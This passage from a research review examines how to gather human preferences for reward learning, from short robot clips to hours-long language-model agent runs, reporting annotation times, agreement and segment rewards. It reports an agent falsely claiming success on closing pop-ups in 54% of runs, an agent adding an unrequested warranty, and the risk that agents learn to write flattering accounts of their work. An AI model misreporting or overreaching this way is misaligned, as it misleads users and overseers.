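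The researchers also tried a smoothing penalty, which discourages large scores and sudden changes between neighbouring steps and requires nothing from the rater. They combined the learned reward with the programmed one at two weights. Three annotators then compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which policy had produced it.

| Reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
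|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Choices with smoothing | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons with smoothing | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Adding reasons to choices clearly helped, but smoothing helped as much or more. Combining the two raised success at one weight and lowered it at the other. Nayak and colleagues do not report how long people took to tick the boxes, so it is unclear whether giving reasons was a better use of their time than making more comparisons.

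They did not ask people to mark the moment that decided their choice, which would address credit assignment more directly. Marking that moment to the nearest second in a 60-second clip gives up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, and narrows down the steps that could have caused the answer. The person may have to replay the clip to find the moment, as the annotators for *RoboGaze* did when locating faults. A reasonable compromise is to ask only about long clips, which have many steps to choose from and where one more question adds relatively little time.

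Annotators can indicate the strength of a preference with one click. *ResponseRank* found stated strength useful, but less useful than agreement between annotators.

### Making people's answers fit the model

The last choice is whether to influence how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this, using three-move clips of the delivery van and, in one case, a different task. They measured how often people's answers matched the choice the target model predicts if people make no random errors.

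| Intervention | People per group | Target model | Match without it | Match with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| | | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
| | | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| | | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
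| | | Regret | 70% | 69% |

In training, people learned to calculate the relevant number and judged six practice pairs without guidance. After a worked example, they judged six more with feedback. The trainers then warned them about the wrong way to judge and gave them a final six with feedback. In the rewording test, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judging by partial return, and another asked which reflected better decision-making, to encourage judging by regret.

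The effects were larger for partial return partly because people already leaned towards regret. They also thought the partial-return rule was worse. People who learned it rated it 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those who learned the regret rule rated theirs 6.3. In a version of the van task with random outcomes, rewording did not significantly affect how well responses matched the model it was meant to encourage.

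People's answers can match a preference model more closely without producing a better agent. People trained to judge by partial return matched that model well, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed poorly. The clips came from random moves, and few pairs showed one van finishing before the other. The partial-return model needs such pairs to determine the constant in its scores, and adding 50 program-generated answers about them improved the results considerably. Training people to judge by regret did lead to better reward functions, and their answers also worked well for a learner that assumed partial return.

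Judging by their pay, trained participants needed about 30 minutes for their 50 answers and untrained ones about 15. In the extra 15 minutes, a participant could give 180 more answers about two-second clips. Training is worth considering for one rater who will work for many hours, but it adds a lot of time for a crowd of people who each answer 50 queries. Changing the question takes no extra time, so the question should at least agree with the model that the learner uses.

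### A plan for two hours

Suppose that a pilot has confirmed a labelling time of 3 + L seconds and that two hours of human time remain. One plan is to spend 80% of the time on two-second clips and 20% on 60-second ones:

| | Short clips | Long clips |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 5,760 seconds | 1,440 seconds |
| Time per query | 5 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Queries | 1,152 | 22 |
| Behaviour shown | 77 minutes | 44 minutes |

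The short queries are for learning the scores of individual steps. About 60 of them should be repeats, which take five minutes in total and help check whether answers are consistent. The designer should hold out another 100 to test whether the reward model predicts answers it was not trained on. That leaves about 990 for training.

The long queries are for checking whether the short ones left out something important. The designer adds up the reward model's scores over each 60-second clip and compares the predicted winner with the person's choice. A model no better than chance would get 16 or more of the 22 right only 2.6% of the time, while one that is right on 80% of such comparisons would do so 87% of the time. Twenty-two queries can therefore detect a model that has learned nothing about long-run behaviour, but not one that is slightly off. Half of the long queries should come midway through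 the two hours, while there is still time to change the plan. After each check, the answers can be added to the training set too.

Several signs suggest that a length is wrong:

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Many short pairs end in "cannot tell", or people keep replaying them | Too short, or lacking context |
| The model predicts new short answers well but fails on the long ones | The short clips leave out something that people care about |
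| Labelling time stops rising with clip length | Too long, so people skim |
| The model could have predicted nearly every long answer | Too long, or the pairs are too unequal |
| Answers change when the last few seconds of both clips are missing | The ending counts for too much |
| People repeat their short answers more consistently than their long ones | Too long to remember or follow |

If the long check fails, an even split of the two hours gives 720 short queries and 57 long ones. The designer should first ask raters why they disagreed with the model. If they mention something that happens within a few seconds, such as a spill, more short clips of that situation will teach the model faster than more long ones. If they mention the order of events or the final result, two-second clips will not be enough, however many are added.

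## What changes when the record is text and runs for hours?

A language-model agent writes text to issue commands, edit files or click through websites, and receives the results as text or screenshots. After working on a piece of software for several hours, it can leave thousands of lines of messages, code and tool output, so comparing two whole runs takes a lot of reading.

If each record has 20,000 words and a person reads 240 words a minute, a pair takes about 167 minutes to read. A person who did nothing else would give fewer than three answers in an eight-hour day, and each answer would still carry at most one bit of information. At 500 words a minute, the speed of the fastest reader in the study of 450-word stories, a pair would take 80 minutes, but code is presumably slower to read than fiction.

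In 167 minutes, the same person could compare 100 pairs of 200-word passages. But a passage from the middle of a run is hard to follow without background. If each pair requires another 400 words about the task and the work done so far, the number drops to 50.

Real annotation projects have taken similar amounts of time. For *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that a model had flagged in agents' runs, which took about 20 minutes per run on one set of tasks and 30 minutes on another that involved code. At 30 minutes each, the 1,794 coding-agent runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) would take one person about 900 hours. Its researchers considered fully manual annotation too expensive and had a language model draft the labels. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each run. This and later checks took roughly 800 hours.

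### Judging less than the whole run

The simplest alternative is to show only the final result. The dataset released with *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains 6,858 votes by people who had asked two agents to build the same website. The researchers kept only votes from users who had spent one to ten minutes trying out the sites. For *LH-Bench* (2026), people also chose between two finished user interfaces, shown side by side in random order, without knowing which agent had built which.

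Raters can easily judge a website by using it, but other results show less about how the agent reached them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), describe an agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for. A rater who checks only that the product was ordered would miss the warranty. Judging only the final result can also be unfair to an agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it. Rosset and colleagues therefore score the outcome and the quality of the work separately.

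An agent's closing message is even less reliable. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on a news site with pop-up banners. The agent based on DeepSeek R1, a model that cannot process images, never detected a banner, but it still reported success in 54% of runs, more than twice as often as any other agent. The researchers concluded that it consistently misled users about closing the banners.

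Single steps work well as the unit when the question is about one action at a time. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled 2,264 actions from 558 runs, after a colleague removed uninformative ones such as waiting. They decided whether each action fitted the user's task or belonged to one of three kinds of misbehaviour. They agreed closely (κ = 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

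Reviewers agree less when a label requires interpretation. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers annotated 32 runs in which agents fixed visual software. They always agreed on whether the agent had seen the relevant behaviour on screen, but less often on labels for the stages of the work, especially on whether the agent had interpreted and diagnosed the problem.

A meaningful segment, such as all the steps that serve one subgoal, gives the rater more context than a single step and less to read than a whole run. But someone has to decide where each segment begins and ends. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note in *Annotrace* that existing annotation tools do not represent steps or tool calls, which leaves the smallest sensible unit unclear. Their tool converts records in six formats into an ordered list of steps, some nested inside others.

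*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) avoids fixed boundaries. It labels each step with the subgoal it serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. A subgoal counts as completed if at least one step completes it, so an agent could save a file correctly, overwrite it ten steps later and still get credit for saving it.

### Sentences, segments and whole responses in training

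Researchers have mainly used short texts to test smaller units for training language models. Assmus and colleagues used SP3O to make a language model's continuations of provocative prompts less toxic. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. The two comparison methods, P3O and Online DPO, learned from the eight pairs of whole continuations. For SP3O, the researchers cut the same continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so the total amount of text to judge stayed about the same.

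The researchers used a program called Detoxify to score each text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They marked the text with the lower score in each pair as preferred if the gap was at least 0.05, and dropped the pair otherwise. They trained with continuations of up to 64, 128 and 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and repeated each run with five random seeds.

With 64-token continuations, SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO and about as much as P3O for a given amount of change to the model. With longer continuations, SP3O reached low toxicity in fewer training steps than the other two methods. This fits the results on simulated robots, where comparing segments also became more useful as trajectories got longer.

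The experiment was unusually well suited to comparing single sentences, because an insult is usually recognisable without the surrounding text. The judge also spent no fixed time on each pair, although longer continuations gave SP3O more pairs to judge. 256 tokens is roughly 190 words, about a hundredth of a 20,000-word record. The experiment gives little evidence about work in which an early sentence matters only because of one hundreds of sentences later.

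Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, left the human task unchanged. People chose between whole responses, and the reward model learned to score segments from those choices:

1. A language model reads each response and estimates how predictable every token is. A new segment starts wherever the next token is hard to predict, because the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning. Segments contain up to about 20 tokens.
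2. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores becomes the score of the response.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula compares the two averages, and the fitting procedure adjusts the segment scores to match the person's choice.
4. During training, every token in a segment receives an equal share of the segment's score.

The researchers trained the same small language model with rewards for different units and compared its answers with those of a reference model. Another language model judged the answers. One version of the win rate corrects for answer length.

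| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 14.4% | 18.9% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 29.1% | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 32.9% | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 34.5% | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Token | 26.5% | 27.8% | 1,940 |

Segments did best on both measures, and they also beat whole responses and tokens with two other starting models. Smaller units were not always better. Single tokens are often word fragments, which are hard to score on their own. The "sentences" were often only clauses, because the procedure also split the text at commas and colons.

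When Yin and colleagues scored segments with a reward model trained on whole responses, the corrected win rate fell to 14.4%, lower than before training. *PAWS* pointed to a similar problem with robots, where a model that had learned to rank segments scored single steps unreliably.

People can judge a short answer as a whole while the learner works with its parts, but averaging the parts' scores may not work for long runs. Suppose one segment scores −10 because the agent deletes a customer's data, and all other segments in both runs score 0. In a response of 20 segments, this lowers the average by 0.5, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the harmless response 62% of the time. In a run of 2,000 segments, it lowers the average by 0.005, and the prediction is 50.1%. If people always prefer the harmless run, the model would have to give the deletion an enormous negative score to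 predict their choices. Yin and colleagues point out that other datasets may need a different way of combining the scores.

### Long records and the preference for longer answers

A longer record gives a person more to read, and judges may also favour the longer of two answers. In the results above, rewarding individual sentences gave a higher win rate than rewarding whole responses, but its answers were 21% longer and the advantage disappeared after correction for length.

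The judge in that test was a language model. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of answers that people had compared in an earlier project. The preferred answers averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. The gap is small and doesn't prove a bias towards length, because a longer answer may be more helpful.

Shorter extracts reduce reading time, but they don't remove any preference for the longer of the two. The designer can pair texts of similar length or add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula as a separate term. With agents, people may sometimes prefer the shorter run, since one that does the same job in half the steps is usually better.

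De Langis and colleagues also recorded how people read. They blurred the text, and 300 participants moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. Three people judged each pair. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the texts. Even so, people disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers. People who compare text may therefore never reach the ending, which may count for too much in video.

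People reread something in 54% of cases, most often the answer they eventually chose. Those who reread an answer tended to agree more with other raters, while longer reading times went with less agreement. Hard pairs would produce both slow reading and disagreement, so the slow reading probably didn't cause the disagreement. If people skip parts of a 140-word answer, they are unlikely to read every line of a 20,000-word record.

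### Do people agree about long runs?

In *BrowserArena*, people compared two web agents on tasks they submitted themselves. They saw the text record of each run and an animation of its steps. They marked steps as correct or explained what had gone wrong, then voted for one agent or a tie. A session typically took about 35 minutes, which presumably included waiting for the agents to finish. The researchers kept 109 votes from 98 users.

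A second group judged 25 of the same pairs without marking the steps. They took 57 seconds per pair on average, which is too short to read two full records. Their majority choice matched the original vote on 63% of the tasks, and on all the remaining tasks once the researchers removed ties. Marking the steps therefore had no visible effect on which agent people preferred. But the comparison wasn't controlled, since the second group hadn't written the tasks. Removing ties also removes many of the close cases.

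Ratings of individual steps can also disagree with the verdict on the whole. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 students and researchers voted on 176 pairs of reports by agents that search the web, and gave 1,281 approving or disapproving marks to the steps behind them. The agent that ranked first on its reports had the lowest approval for its steps, at 75%, compared with 90% and 91% for the other two. The paper suggests this may be because its steps appeared in a loose order with short, abstract descriptions. If so, the marks partly measured how well the record was written, and a reward model trained on them could teach an agent to write more appealing descriptions of its work.

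Detailed evidence changed more verdicts in the study by Rosset and colleagues. Two people judged each of 106 web-agent runs against a list of criteria, then saw an automatic judge's verdict and its scores for each criterion. The raters changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge's output showed a failure they had missed. Some may have deferred to the judge, which the study can't rule out because it didn't test how people react to a confident but wrong verdict. If most of the changes were justified, people tend to mistake failure for success in long runs, and adding more raters would not cancel out that error.

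Other projects measured agreement on who or what caused a failure. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students judged whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. In failed runs, they marked the root cause and the first visible sign of failure as separate steps. For *CodeTracer* (2026), the researchers worked backwards from a failing test and asked at each step what had led to it. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for the critical error in each run, using a model's suggestions and details of the failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 22 students looked for the root cause in failed runs that averaged 156 steps.

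| Work | Question | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did the run succeed? | 89% to 99% (κ 0.77 to 0.88) |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did the run succeed? | κ 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did the agent work well? | κ 0.36 to 0.45 |
| Anupam and colleagues | Which of two runs is better? | 58%, or 83% without ties |
| *CodeTracer* | Which step caused the failure? | κ 0.73 |
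| *TRAJDEBUG* | Which step caused the failure? | κ 0.91, or 0.67 on longer runs with more code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step caused the failure? | 40% exact, 50% within five steps |

The tasks and definitions differ too much to rank these figures. In Zhang and colleagues' project, 38% of paired answers were more than 20 steps apart, so a training method that needs the exact step would often receive conflicting labels. *TRAJDEBUG* also reports lower agreement on longer runs, though the amount of code may explain part of the difference.

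### Steps that only later events can settle

Cutting a run into segments works only if a person can judge each segment from its contents alone. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. It later checked the budget and corrected a separate mistake, but the hotel total stayed wrong until the end. Someone who read only the steps where the agent noted the prices might see nothing wrong.

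In their failed runs, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before the end in 28% of runs. If the consequences appear only at the end, a segment has to cover about a third of an average run to show both the root cause and its consequences. Shorter segments would put them in different queries, and the rater might then approve the early mistake and blame a later step that only exposed it.

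Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the effect of a step by restarting the agent. Let $h_t$ be the record up to step t. Its value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left:

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t), \qquad \Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

The drop Δ is how much step t reduced the agent's chance of success. If an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time, the drops over a failed run add up to 0.6, so the method can divide responsibility for the failure among several steps.

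The researchers rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many points in 47 failed coding runs and let the agent continue from each point several times. They needed an average of 331 continuations per run. A software engineer who had not seen the results searched 30 of the failed runs for the first mistake and marked a step in 23 of them. Ten of those steps came after the agent's chance of success had fallen below 15% for good. The researchers directly tested ten of the 23 marked steps, and at five of them the chance of success did not drop.

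Four language models did no better, placing only 7 of their 162 marks on the step with the largest drop. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the models' marks lowered it slightly.

The human result comes from one person and ten steps. A step may also have been harmful even if the chance of success didn't drop, because the measure compares the step with what this agent usually does. Suppose an agent misreads a file nine times out of ten, and succeeds 90% of the time after reading it correctly but only 5% of the time after misreading it. Its chance of success before opening the file is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. Misreading the file lowers that by only 8.5 points, even though the agent's chance would have been 85 points higher if it had read the file correctly. Regret compares the step with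 the best available action, so it would be the full 85 points.

Restarts also require a task with an automatic test and an environment that the system can rebuild exactly. Shen and colleagues could do this for 74% of the runs they tried. If there is no test, a designer can show the rater a step and the later passage where its effect appears, and skip the part in between. The learner must then account for what happened after the step, as it would for a clip whose caption reveals the outcome.

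### Letting a model summarise the runs

Two 500-word summaries take about four minutes to read, a fortieth of the time for two 20,000-word records. Summaries save the most time on the runs that are too long for people to read in full. But a summary describes the agent's behaviour instead of showing it as a video extract does, so it may be wrong as well as incomplete. The agent being judged should not write its own summary, because agents can falsely report success, as they did in *BrowserArena*.

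Researchers who annotate long runs have generally used summaries as a guide, not as evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave annotators a model's factual summaries to help them navigate each record, but required them to base every label on the original steps. For *Failure as a Process*, a model drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed the complete run. Their agreement was high (κ between 0.78 and 0.94), though this may be partly because they started from the same draft. *TRAJDEBUG* checked for this kind of influence by measuring how often the final labels matched each model's suggestions.

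Evidence on what summaries leave out is mostly indirect. Rosset and colleagues compared automatic judges that ran on the same language model but were given different selections of screenshots. A judge given the screenshots most relevant to each criterion matched human verdicts in 81% of 140 runs, while one given those most relevant to the task as a whole matched 64%. The researchers attribute the difference to the selection of screenshots, but the systems also differed in other ways, including whether they used a list of criteria. Selecting evidence for the whole task may therefore hide details that decide a particular criterion. There appears to be no comparable test in which people choose between two runs from summaries and then again from the full records.

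An omission from a summary would affect every rater who reads it, so agreement between raters would not reveal the omission. One safeguard is to link each claim in the summary to the original steps and have raters read the most important steps. With a 500-word summary and 2,000 words of original text per run, a pair of runs takes 21 minutes to read.

Another safeguard is to have someone read a random sample of pairs in full. Checking one pair in 20 adds about 8 minutes per pair on average, which brings the total to 12.5 minutes, less than 8% of the 167 minutes it takes to read a pair in full. A sample this small reliably finds only frequent problems. If summaries hide something decisive in 10% of pairs, checking five pairs out of 100 has a 41% chance of including an affected pair.
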